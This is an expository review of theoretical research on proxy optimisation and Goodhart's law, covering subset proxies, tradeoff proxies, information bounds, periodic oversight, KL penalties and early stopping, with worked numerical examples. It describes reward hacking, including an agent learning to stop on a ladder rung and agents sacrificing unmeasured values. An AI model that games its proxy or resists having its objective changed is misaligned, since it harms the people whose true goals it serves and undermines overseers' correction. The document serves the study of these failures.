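The conditions also differ in how precisely true utility must be defined. Compactness still holds after a change of scale or zero point, such as replacing U with 3U + 7, but fails when x + y is replaced with σ(x + y). Actual Balance still holds after that replacement because it depends only on how utility ranks the states. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, so it holds even if utility is 1 at (3.32, 3.32) and 0 at every other feasible state.

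| Condition | What follows for the final state | Changes to true utility that it survives | From (3, 3) | From (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | As bad as one likes, if a lower bound is low enough | Positive rescaling and shifting | Holds | Holds |
| Minimal Balance | Not the best feasible state | Any that keep the same best states | Holds | Holds |
| Actual Balance | Worse than the starting state | Any that keep the order of states | Holds | Fails |

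An evaluator who doubts that anyone can quantify beauty can still accept Actual Balance, because she only has to judge whether the present world is better than one without beauty.

The argument also covers a proxy that has no value of its own. Suppose true utility is x alone, and the evaluator uses y because the two have tended to rise together. Theorem 1 still applies, because its proof requires only that the proxy and the constraint rise with their attributes. The agent drives x to its lower bound to free resources for y, which destroys the correlation that led the evaluator to use y. Actual Balance then requires only that x start above its lower bound.

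### Putting a number on the loss

A harmful proxy may still be the best option if measuring everything costs too much. To compare the options, Neth defines two kinds of proxy loss, where z is the state that maximises the proxy and s(0) is the starting state:

- Ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible true utility minus U(z).
- Actual proxy loss is U(s(0)) − U(z).

Minimal Balance makes the ideal loss positive, and Actual Balance makes the actual loss positive. In the example, the ideal loss is about 2.40 (6.64 − 4.25, subtracted before rounding). The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2).

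Suppose full measurement lets the evaluator find and maximise true utility, but the effort subtracts c from her utility. Full measurement beats the proxy when c is below the ideal loss of 2.40, but doing nothing is sometimes better than both. From (3, 3), even a perfect optimiser can add only 0.64 to true utility. If c is 1, full measurement leaves her with 5.64, which is better than the proxy's 4.25 but worse than the 6 she already has. From (2, 2), doing nothing is never best, so she should use full measurement if c is below 2.40 and the proxy otherwise.

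These comparisons depend on the size of the utility differences between states as well as the order of the states. Under σ(x + y), the ideal loss is only 0.013 and the actual loss from (3, 3) is 0.012, although the states and their order are unchanged. The losses are meaningful only if the evaluator can express the cost of measurement on the same scale as true utility. The comparisons also require that a single state maximises the proxy. If several do, Neth suggests using the one with the lowest true utility.

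### How much Actual Balance assumes

By Theorem 1, the agent ends in a state with k at its lower bound, and by Actual Balance, all such states are worse than the present. Most of the conclusion that the agent does harm is therefore already contained in Actual Balance. Theorem 2 instead derives harm from the general shape of utility and the constraint, though only for low enough bounds.

The argument is still not circular. A head of department might agree that research of no significance would be worse than what her staff produce now, but doubt that rewarding publication counts would lead to that outcome. Theorem 1 addresses this doubt if the agent optimises thoroughly and can turn any neglected attribute into more papers.

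Actual Balance also depends on the lower bounds, which Neth objects to in the case of compactness. At (2, 2), it fails when beauty cannot fall below 0 and holds when beauty can fall to −1, with the switch at a bound of about −0.26. The evaluator now has to judge the bounds in her own world, whereas Theorem 2 only states that some sufficiently low bound exists.

Actual Balance is a stronger condition than the argument needs. Suppose the example has a third attribute, knowledge, and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y + 2^w ≤ 20. True utility is x + y + w, and the starting state is (2, 2, 2), with utility 6. The evaluator still measures only happiness. A state without beauty can be better than the start, since happiness and knowledge can each reach 3.25, for a utility of 6.50. The same is true of a state without knowledge, so Actual Balance fails. But the agent gives up both beauty and knowledge and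 ends at (4.17, 0, 0), where utility is 4.17. It would be enough to assume that the starting state is better than every feasible state with *all* unmeasured attributes at their lower bounds.

To check either version in a real case, an evaluator has to identify what she leaves unmeasured, work out how low it could go, and compare the present with the best outcome still possible at that level. This is easy when the attribute is something people cannot live without. It is harder when a large enough gain elsewhere might make up for the loss, because the answer then depends on how large the gain could be. If the resource limit in the two-attribute example rose from 20 to 100, an agent that maximised happiness would reach a utility of 6.63, more than the initial 6 at (3, 3). Actual Balance would no longer hold, and the same proxy would do good.

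Neth supports Actual Balance with the story of Chesterton's fence, which warns against removing a fence before finding out why it is there. On this view, the world is already somewhat balanced, and for reasons. This seems right for a department with a decent research culture. The argument is weaker where the status quo is poor, as at (2, 2), and people often turn to optimisation because they think it is.

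Past data are a limited guide too. Publication counts may have tracked good research for years when nobody's salary depended on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that such a correlation does not show that maximising the measure will maximise the target. It says a proxy needs validation under the pressures it will guide, though not every proxy becomes harmful. Even a trial under real pressure can mislead if it is short. From (3, 3), true utility first rises to 6.58, so an early reviewer would recommend carrying on.

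### Only in the long run

Both Balance conditions depend on Theorem 1, so, like the theorem, they don't establish how soon harm begins. On the path in the table above, the evaluator is no worse off than at the start until happiness passes 4, which is 94 per cent of the highest value it can reach. An agent that stopped before then would do no harm, even though Actual Balance holds.

Neth quotes Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but thinks it foolish to hope that we will be dead before proxies fail. That is a fair reason to study the long run, though it gives no estimate of how long it is. Two other papers assume more about the agent. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) assumes that the agent learns by policy gradient, a method that adjusts a policy step by step towards higher reward. Whether an error in the proxy does harm then depends partly on the initial policy. A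 bad output with only a middling proxy score can delay progress if the initial policy produces it more often than the best output. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) limits the agent's capabilities instead and, like Actual Balance, compares the outcome with the present. Under a further condition, however little the designers can communicate about the true reward, limiting the agent's capabilities enough ensures that some proxy improves on the present.

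Few responses to Neth's paper have appeared so far. Cross and colleagues (August 2026) credit him with showing that the original model considers too few types of proxy, but they do not address his argument against compactness. Their results avoid the problem of bounded utility because they count an outcome as catastrophic when human value ends at or below a chosen level, without requiring that it could fall indefinitely. They also build on his remark that a proxy might include every attribute and still get the tradeoffs between them wrong.

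## A proxy that counts every attribute but weighs them wrongly

An evaluator who measures every attribute to avoid the harm caused by subset proxies must still decide how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another. Neth gives the example of someone who cares about a weighted sum αx + βy, has no idea what the weights are, and uses x + y instead.

Cross and colleagues use the term "tradeoff proxy" for a continuous function that increases with every attribute in true utility but may trade the attributes off at different rates from true utility. They ask how badly an agent can do with such a proxy.

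### A restaurant with two goals

Their example is an agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant on a fixed budget. It has accurate data on both of its intended goals, the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Buying cheaper ingredients lets it serve more meals but makes customers less satisfied.

To put numbers on this, let m be the number of meals in tens and q be satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose the budget allows any combination with m² + q² ≤ 100, and true utility is m + 2q, so that a point of satisfaction is worth 20 meals. Different proxies then lead to different restaurants:

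| Proxy | Meals (tens) | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| m + 2q (correct) | 4.47 | 8.94 | 22.36 |
| m + q | 7.07 | 7.07 | 21.21 |
| 2m + q | 8.94 | 4.47 | 17.89 |
| 10m + q | 9.95 | 1.00 | 11.94 |
| m + q²/40 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Optimising the unweighted sum loses only about 5 per cent of the achievable utility, although the sum undervalues satisfaction by half. Optimising with the weights swapped loses 20 per cent. If the restaurant now serves 60 meals at a satisfaction of 6, its true utility is 18. Optimising the unweighted sum would raise that utility, while using the swapped weights would lower it slightly.

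An agent optimising the last proxy gives up satisfaction entirely, even though the proxy rises with satisfaction. Under this proxy, the first point of satisfaction is worth a quarter of a meal and the tenth is worth nearly five meals. Because the first points are worth so little, the agent always gains by trading them for meals.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Cross and colleagues describe the agent by its optimising power, a number k that starts at 0. An optimiser takes a target function, an initial probability for each state of the world and a value of k, and returns new probabilities. At k = 0, the probabilities stay the same. As k grows, the average value of the target never falls. As k goes to infinity, this average approaches the highest value the target can take, so almost all the probability moves to states whose value is close to that maximum. For example, the Boltzmann optimiser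 multiplies the initial probability of each state by e^(k × target value) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

A proxy is *η-catastrophic* if the average true utility ends up at η or lower as k goes to infinity, where η (eta) is a number below the best achievable utility and no lower than the worst. If η equals the worst, the proxy is called *catastrophic*.

The definition is demanding because this must happen for every optimiser and every initial distribution that gives all states a chance. If a proxy rates a wonderful state and a terrible one equally highly, some optimisers will end in the wonderful state, so the proxy doesn't count as catastrophic. In a companion essay, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, Cross suggests reading the condition as if the humans could choose how the agent optimises, but no choice would avoid the bad outcome if the proxy were catastrophic.

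### Theorem 6.1

The theorem uses the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. In the restaurant example, it is the arc from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The frontier may also include limits of feasible states.

*If the set of feasible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the Pareto frontier has true utility of η or less.*

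The lowest true utility on the restaurant's frontier is 10, at (10, 0). So some tradeoff proxy lowers true utility to 10, but none is guaranteed to lower it further.

One direction of the proof is short. A tradeoff proxy rises with every attribute, so its maximum must lie on the frontier, where no other feasible state is an improvement. Some optimiser reaches that maximum, so if the proxy is η-catastrophic, true utility there is at most η.

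The proof of the other direction starts from any point on the frontier with utility of at most η. No feasible state has at least as much of every attribute as this point does and more of some. With two attributes, one can therefore draw a downward-sloping curve, shaped like a slightly opened L with its corner at this point, that touches the feasible region only there. The proxy is how far each state lies beyond the curve, measured along the diagonal. It rises with both attributes, and the chosen point is its only maximum among feasible states. The published proof constructs the corresponding surface for any number of attributes.

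Measuring every attribute provides some safety, because the agent ends on the frontier. It won't waste ingredients, or end with no meals served and customers unhappy. A tradeoff proxy can be fully catastrophic only if the feasible region contains a state that no other feasible state improves on and that improves on no other feasible state. Cross and colleagues give the example of a rhombus with two such corners, but call such regions not terribly natural. Attributes that don't compete at all are equally unusual. If they didn't compete, the kitchen could serve 100 meals at a satisfaction of 10, and every tradeoff proxy would lead the agent there.

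States on the frontier can still be terrible. In the earlier example, true utility is −e^(−s1) − e^(−s2) and s1 + s2 can be at most 2. If neither attribute can fall below −3 and the agent's proxy is 1.01 × s1 + s2, the proxy's exchange rate is wrong by only 1 per cent at the best state, (1, 1). But each unit moved from s2 to s1 adds 0.01 to the proxy, so the agent moves everything it can and ends at (5, −3), just as it would if the proxy left out s2. True utility there is −20.09, compared with −0.74 at the best state. Fixing the exchange rate is a bigger mistake than getting it wrong by 1 per cent, because s2 matters more as it becomes scarce. In the restaurant example, errors in the weights did less damage because each further meal reduced satisfaction by more than the last.

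The theorem on subset proxies applies to every proxy that omits an attribute, but Theorem 6.1 shows only that at least one of infinitely many tradeoff proxies is bad.

### Passing a test on almost every state

Cross and colleagues also consider researchers who compare the agent's values with human values state by state, and deploy the agent if the two rarely differ. In their first example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the setting rated 0 makes two trains crash. The agent gives the first three settings the same ratings as people do but rates the crash at 1.

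If all four settings are equally likely before optimisation, the chance of a crash is 25 per cent. A Boltzmann optimiser raises it to 70 per cent at k = 10 and above 99 per cent at k = 50, while average human value falls from 0.5 to 0.26 and then to 0.006. This agent would pass a test that allows one wrong state in four. In general, if people rate no state as perfect, a test on a finite set of states excludes all catastrophic proxies only if it allows no errors. With ten switches, there would be 1,024 settings to check.

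The more states people rate as perfect, the more states a proxy must get wrong to be catastrophic. If people give the maximum score to 10 of 100 states and differ in how they rate the rest, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about at least 11. It must mark down all ten perfect states, since otherwise some optimiser could end in one of them, and it must mark up one of the worst states.

In a continuous world, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box, no test of this type is strict enough. Suppose the researchers require the agent's values to be within 0.01 of human values on all but one in a million sampled states. The agent's value function could be the human one with its highest values trimmed slightly and a thin spike added that reaches 1 at the worst state. If the spike is thin enough, the samples will almost never hit it, but a sufficiently powerful optimiser will find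 it.

A guarantee that covers every state would be much better. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a bound which implies that if a proxy is never wrong by more than d, the state it ranks highest is at most 2d worse than the best one. Optimising a proxy that is within 0.05 of true utility everywhere can therefore lose at most 0.1 of utility. Cross agrees in the essay that such a condition excludes the worst proxies, but doubts that anyone could enforce it, because a change in one small region can violate it.

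### From existence to likelihood

None of these theorems gives the probability that training produces a catastrophic proxy, as Cross and colleagues stress. They call the spike unnatural and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

An estimate of the probability would have to start from what a particular training method tends to learn. Assuming that training favours simple functions is not enough, because how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. According to Cross and colleagues, the choice of language (formally, of a universal Turing machine) can make the probability of a given function as large or as small as one likes.

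Ordinary training can produce wrong weights. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an experiment by Christiano and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must climb a ladder to reach a key. People prefer clips in which the player gets closer to the key. The reward model learned from these preferences to score being near the top of the ladder as valuable in itself, and the trained agent stopped on the top rung.

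In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use a three-state example to show how severe this confusion can be. An agent waits in a common state, with a 1 in 100 chance at each step of reaching an intermediate goal. Each step at the intermediate goal gives a reward of −1. From there the agent can move to the final goal, which gives a reward of 100 and returns it to the common state. This loop takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

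Suppose the proxy mistakenly assigns a reward of 5 to the intermediate goal. Under the proxy, staying there earns 5 per step, while going round the loop earns only 1.03. The agent therefore stays and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. Any proxy reward above about 1 for the intermediate goal would have the same effect, even though the final goal is worth 100. As with a tradeoff proxy, the agent goes wrong even though its objective omits nothing, but this is not strictly a tradeoff proxy because time at the intermediate goal lowers true reward.

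### How much information a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the same three researchers instead ask how much information about the evaluator's true reward a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. In their model, the reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent reached it. For an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid, the outcome might be the whole sequence of requests, data and logs it will observe. True rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the model avoids Neth's objection to utilities that can fall without limit.

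The evaluator fixes the proxy before the agent learns how its environment works. The agent then learns this completely and chooses the policy with the highest average proxy reward. The bound depends on three numbers:

- The baseline q describes what happens when such an agent maximises a reward function chosen without any information about the environment or the true one. It is the average true reward that results, plus half its standard deviation. It should be close to 0, since the agent might rearrange the world into something nobody wants.
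- The safety threshold v is the lowest average true reward that does not count as catastrophic. It lies between q and the best average available to a policy chosen in complete ignorance. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and does neither good nor harm.
- The attainability p is the chance that an agent that knows its environment can bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The bound uses the most attainable outcome.

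Theorem 1 of the paper says that, under assumptions about how rewards are distributed, an agent can reach the threshold only if the proxy contains at least

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward. Any fixed-length message from which one could construct the proxy must be at least this long.

The paper illustrates the formula with a case in which every outcome is either safe (reward 1) or unsafe (reward 0). The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The evaluator doesn't know which, so naming a single safe outcome is almost useless. She needs to name a good first choice for every group. If 1 outcome in 100 is safe and she wants the agent's choice to be safe half the time, raising the chance from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 2.33 bits per group. The total for a million groups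 is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 0.3 megabytes.

The theorem gives the same figure for v = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = 1 in a million. The result changes with each input as follows:

| Threshold v | Baseline q | Attainability p | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a thousand | 291 bytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 0.29 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 291 megabytes |
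| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 291 gigabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 1 in a million | 1.12 megabytes |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 0.03 megabytes |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 0.69 megabytes |

The bound depends most on how attainable the best outcome is. Making that outcome a thousand times harder to attain multiplies the bound by a thousand, while making the baseline ten thousand times smaller multiplies it by less than four.

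Although 0.3 megabytes is a small file, the evaluator would need at least 2.3 million choices between two clips to convey it, because each choice conveys at most one bit. The simulated backflip took about 900 choices. At a trillion to one, even a very large programme of human feedback would fall far short. The bound is only a minimum, and a proxy that meets it can still be unsafe.

The paper suggests much larger numbers for a coding agent. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the contingency list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. This inference seems hasty, because the factor in square brackets measures how hard it is to pick out *some* safe outcome, which can take far fewer bits than describing one in full. With a threshold of 0.5, that factor reaches a terabyte only if q is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The bound can still be prohibitive without such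 a small q, but then nearly all of the difficulty must come from low attainability.

### Rewards that are independent of each other

Theorem 1 assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that they are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. Under this assumption, someone who learned that a blackout at noon is terrible would learn nothing about a blackout a minute later. In practice, people tend to value similar outcomes similarly, and they rely on this whenever they teach by example.

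The paper's Theorem 2 partly relaxes this assumption. It sorts outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same reward and the rewards of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. This could make the bound much lower, because the agent only has to bring about some outcome in the cell. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent 1 in a million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63 per cent, and with v = 0.5 and q = 0.01 the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to less than 4.

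The paper argues that generalisation is unlikely to help this much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. If the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell is no more attainable than a single outcome, and the bound does not fall at all. That condition is plausible for a cell containing two blackouts a minute apart, but less so for a broad cell such as "the grid keeps running and nobody is hurt", which includes very different outcomes, some of them attainable in almost any environment. Theorem 2 also assumes that the agent already knows how the evaluator sorts outcomes into cells, so it does not count the information needed to teach the agent this.

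## Changing the proxy, freezing what is unmeasured, or stopping early

So far, the evaluator has picked one proxy and left the agent to optimise it indefinitely. Real evaluators can tell an agent to leave some things alone, give it a new objective when circumstances change, or switch it off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse such remedies in their attribute model. They keep the compactness condition and also assume that true utility is concave and the constraint function convex. Roughly, this means that as an attribute grows, each further unit adds no more utility than the last and requires at least as many resources.

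The exponential example meets these conditions. Its true utility is −e^(−s1) − e^(−s2), and the two attributes can add up to at most 2. The best state is (1, 1), where true utility is −0.74.

### Leaving the unmeasured attributes alone

The simplest remedy forbids the agent from changing any attribute that its proxy leaves out. The proxy is true utility with the unmeasured attributes fixed at their starting values. Proposition 2 of the paper states that this proxy equals true utility in every state the agent is allowed to visit, so raising the proxy also raises true utility.

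Suppose the world starts at (0, 0), where true utility is −2, and the evaluator measures only s1. If s2 is frozen at 0, the agent raises s1 to 2, which raises true utility to −1.14. Without the freeze, and with a lower bound of −3 on s2, true utility would fall to −20.09.

The freeze also rules out improvements. The agent cannot reach (1, 1) from (0, 0), because it may not raise s2 either. From (−3, 5) it can do nothing, because the two attributes already use up all the resources. True utility stays at −20.09, although moving four units from s2 to s1 would lead to the best state.

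The evaluator also has to get the proxy right for the attributes it includes. If it includes only one, any function that increases with that attribute will do. If it includes several, she has to know how they trade off against each other, which may depend on the frozen attributes. For example, extra ad revenue might be worth less on a platform whose users are miserable. If she gets these tradeoffs wrong, the problems of tradeoff proxies return.

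Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell doubt that such an agent would be easy to build, since it would have to avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to limit side effects by restricting changes to the world as a whole. This avoids the need for a list, but it also restricts changes that the evaluator would welcome.

### Checking in at regular intervals

In the paper's second remedy, the evaluator looks at the state of the world at fixed intervals. At each check, she keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the agent off. Between checks, the agent pursues the current proxy.

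Without further assumptions, checking on the agent doesn't help. Suppose the world is at (−1, 1), where true utility is −3.09. Before the first check, the agent might raise s1 by 0.1 and lower s2 by 10, which improves its proxy but reduces true utility to about −8,106. Every incomplete proxy allows a similar loss, so an evaluator who wants the best guaranteed result should switch the agent off immediately and gain nothing (Proposition 3).

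Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsatisfying and then assume that the agent is efficient, meaning it doesn't waste resources. An efficient agent moves to a state only if no other feasible state does at least as well on the proxy while changing at least one attribute less and none more. It can still reduce content diversity, but only as far as needed to raise revenue or engagement.

If the agent is efficient, the evaluator can choose a proxy that is safe for a while. If the proxy can contain J attributes, she should include the J with the highest sensitivities, meaning those where a unit of resource currently adds most to true utility. By Theorem 3, every gain in the proxy is then also a gain in true utility within some region around the current state. In this region, the agent only moves resources from attributes where they add less to true utility to attributes where they add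 more.

At (−1, 1), s1 has a sensitivity of 2.72 and s2 has a sensitivity of 0.37, so the proxy should be s1. The agent uses the two spare units of resource to reach (1, 1), where both sensitivities are 0.37. If it continued to (1.5, 0.5), s2 would be the more sensitive attribute and true utility would fall from −0.74 to −0.83. The evaluator therefore has to step in at (1, 1).

Whether she can do so depends on the agent's speed. Proposition 4 guarantees improvement only if the agent cannot leave the safe region between two checks. If s1 rises by 1 a day and she checks daily, she finds the agent at (1, 1) on the second day. If she checks weekly, she might find it at (6, −4), where true utility is −54.60.

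Efficiency is a strong assumption, because the proxy gives the agent no reason to avoid wasting attributes that it omits. A robot that breaks a vase it could easily have avoided scores the same as one that walks around it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the agent must also let the evaluator change the proxy.

### Trading the least sensitive attribute for the most sensitive

The method can also get stuck. With a third attribute of the same kind, a limit of 3 on the sum of the three, and the world at (0, 0, 3), the sensitivities are 1, 1 and 0.05. If the proxy can contain only s1, an efficient agent might take resources from s2 instead of s3, which would lower true utility. In general, the guarantee no longer holds once the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal. In this example, they are equal when true utility is −2.05, compared with −1.10 at the best state, (1, 1, 1).

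Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell solve this by combining the two remedies. At each check, the evaluator builds a proxy from only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute, and the agent holds all the others constant. Proposition 5 states that this process converges to the best feasible state. If each round lasts long enough for the agent to finish, the example might go like this:

| Round | Attributes in the proxy | State afterwards | True utility |
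|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0, 0, 3) | −2.05 |
| 1 | s1 and s3 | (1.5, 0, 1.5) | −1.45 |
| 2 | s1 and s2 | (0.75, 0.75, 1.5) | −1.17 |
| 3 | s1 and s3 | (1.13, 0.75, 1.13) | −1.12 |
| 4 | s1 and s2 | (0.94, 0.94, 1.13) | −1.11 |

Each round increases true utility unless the sensitivities are already equal. Once they are equal and the agent has used all the resources, no better state exists, because utility is concave and the constraint is convex.

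The published proof does not account for the lower bounds. Suppose that s3 cannot fall below 2 and the state is (0, 1, 2). The proxy then contains s1 and s3, but the agent cannot take anything from s3, so the process stops even though moving half a unit from s2 to s1 would still help. The evaluator can avoid this by excluding attributes at their lower bounds when choosing the least sensitive one.

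### Can the evaluator know enough?

Neth objects that this strategy requires the evaluator to be able to measure every attribute, which she supposedly cannot do, because different attributes enter the proxy at different times. To find their sensitivities, she must also know how true utility responds to each attribute. He asks why she would need a proxy if she could do all this. He adds that the agent would have to hold unmeasured attributes constant and that the result relies on compactness, which excludes bounded utility functions.

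How damaging this is depends on why the proxy is incomplete. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent's objective can include only part of the state, but the evaluator sees the whole state at every check. This roughly describes a company that can audit everything once a year but cannot build all of it into its ranking system. The model does not fit their own recommender example, because the designers there find community well-being extremely hard to measure at any time.

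Neth still accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent harm. The information bound in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* is another reason to keep changing it, because the bound applies to a proxy that the evaluator fixes before the agent learns about its environment. In the earlier calculation with a million groups of outcomes, nearly all of the 2.3 million bits concerned groups that would turn out to be unattainable. If the agent could first find out which group was attainable and then ask the evaluator about that group, it would need only about 2.3 bits. The paper recommends this kind of continual learning but leaves open when it would prevent a catastrophe.

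Another option is to use several proxies at once. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains agents against a set of plausible proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward. This can help when the proxies have different flaws, but Neth notes that a set of proxies can still miss attributes that nobody can measure. Suppose five proxies depend only on the same measured attributes and rise with them, and an agent maximises the lowest of the five scores. That lowest score also depends only on the measured attributes and rises with them, so Theorem 1 still applies and the unmeasured attributes still fall to their lower bounds.

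### Paying less for what can be measured

An evaluator who cannot improve her proxy can reduce how much depends on it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows when an employer should do this. One of its examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to concentrate on the basic skills tested.

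In the model, a teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills (t1) and into higher-order thinking (t2). Test scores measure t1 with some random error, and nothing measures t2. The teacher receives a fixed wage plus α for each point of the test score. B(t1, t2) is the benefit to the school and C(t1, t2) is the personal cost to the teacher. If the teacher does some of both tasks, the best α is

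α = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) / (1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22)).

Here B1 and B2 are the benefits of slightly more effort on each task, and the double subscripts mark second derivatives of the cost. C12 is positive if working more on one task makes the other more tiring. r is the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the error in the scores.

The numerator is the net benefit of drawing more effort into basic skills. Each extra unit of t1 brings the school B1, but it also leads the teacher to cut t2 by C12/C22 units, each worth B2. The denominator reflects the cost of making the teacher's income depend on noisy scores. If B1, C11, C22 and rσ² are all 1, the formula gives the following results:

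| Value of unmeasured task (B2) | Competition between tasks (C12) | Best α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 (they help each other) | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.29 |

In the fourth row, the numerator is zero, so the school should ignore the test scores when setting pay, even if they are perfectly accurate. In the last row, it would ideally pay teachers less for higher scores.

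The paper's Proposition 1 covers a more extreme case. A homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not whether he is careful, and a job done without any care is worthless to her. The contractor finds both kinds of work equally tiring and is willing to work up to a certain number of hours without a bonus. With a fixed wage, he doesn't mind how he divides these hours, so he follows her wishes. If he gets any bonus for speed, he puts all his effort into speed and the job is worthless. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if he doesn't mind risk.

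This argument assumes the contractor is willing to do some careful work unpaid. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is realistic for people, but an AI agent that cares only about its proxy has no reason to do unrewarded work. Scaling down its reward doesn't help, because the policy that maximises a tenth of the proxy also maximises the proxy. To weaken the agent's incentive, the designer has to give the agent something else to weigh against the proxy.

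Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting jobs, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest. This works because the tasks compete only for a worker's attention. Splitting jobs would not be enough in the attribute model, since an agent with a narrow job could still take resources from everything else.

### The Goldilocks theorem

One common way to give the proxy some competition is to penalise the agent for departing from its original behaviour. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* analyses this approach. At first, the agent knows nothing about its environment and picks at random from the policies that look best in that state of ignorance. Their average true reward is the contemporary value, V0. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses new probabilities P for its policies to maximise

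λ × (average proxy reward under P) − D(P, P0).

P0 is the original set of probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent keeps its original behaviour, and as λ grows it gives more weight to policies with a high proxy reward.

According to the paper's Theorem 3 (Goldilocks' Law), even if the proxy is allowed to contain only a tiny amount of information about the true reward, some proxy within that limit and some λ above 0 give an average true reward above V0. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the policies that looked equally good at first sometimes turn out to differ in true reward.

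The proof uses a proxy equal to the true reward multiplied by a small number η, plus random noise. A smaller η makes the proxy less informative. As λ rises from 0, the average true reward initially rises at a rate of η times the variance of true reward among the original policies (averaged over the situations the agent might face). This rate is positive, so a small enough λ must raise the average true reward.

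The gain can be tiny. Suppose there are two policies, one with a true reward of 0.6 and the other 0.4, and the agent at first does not know which is which. V0 is then 0.5 and the variance is 0.01. If η is 0.1, the average true reward initially rises by 0.001 per unit of λ. With noise of variance 1 on each outcome's reward, even unlimited pressure would add only about 0.001, whereas an agent that knew the true reward would gain 0.1.

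The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but it gives designers no way to find them and doesn't guarantee a gain of any particular size. It also doesn't cover the proxy a designer already has, because the proof uses a proxy with random errors, while a subset proxy has systematic ones. However, the same calculation applies to any proxy. The initial rate is then the average covariance between proxy reward and true reward among the original policies. Weak optimisation of test scores therefore helps at first if, among the ways teachers already teach, those that raise scores also tend to be better overall, but the calculation doesn't show how far to optimise.

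Developers of language models already use such penalties. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the shared idea as keeping the policy close to the behaviour on which the proxy is reliable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a KL penalty limits changes in behaviour directly, whereas a cap on edits to a model's instructions does not, since a small edit can change behaviour a lot. Any limit that keeps an agent close to its original behaviour also prevents it from finding much better behaviour.

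### Stopping at a safe angle

If a designer knows roughly how wrong her proxy could be, she can work out when to stop optimising it without observing the true reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues derived a rule for this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The average return is then a linear function of these frequencies, so every reward function has a direction in which its return rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards differ.

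The available policies form a solid with flat faces. An optimiser that starts inside it first moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's direction is below 90 degrees, true return rises too. When the optimiser reaches a face, it must turn and move along it, and each later turn takes it further from the proxy's direction.

Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most 30 degrees. When the optimiser's path is 50 degrees from the proxy's direction, it is at most 80 degrees from the true one, so true return is still rising. At 70 degrees from the proxy, the path could be 100 degrees from the true direction, and true return could be falling even though the proxy is still rising at about a third of its original rate. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the designer should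 stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin(θ) times its original rate.

The same geometry applies to Neth's example of happiness and beauty, where true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and the angle between them is 45 degrees. From (3, 3), the agent increases happiness to 3.58, when it runs out of spare resources. To continue, it would have to turn by 56 degrees, so the rule stops it there. True utility is 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. But if the evaluator wrongly believed that the angle was at most 5 degrees, the agent would continue to (4.20, 0.69), where true utility is only 4.89. The evaluator can use the rule without measuring beauty, as long as she knows roughly how much it matters.

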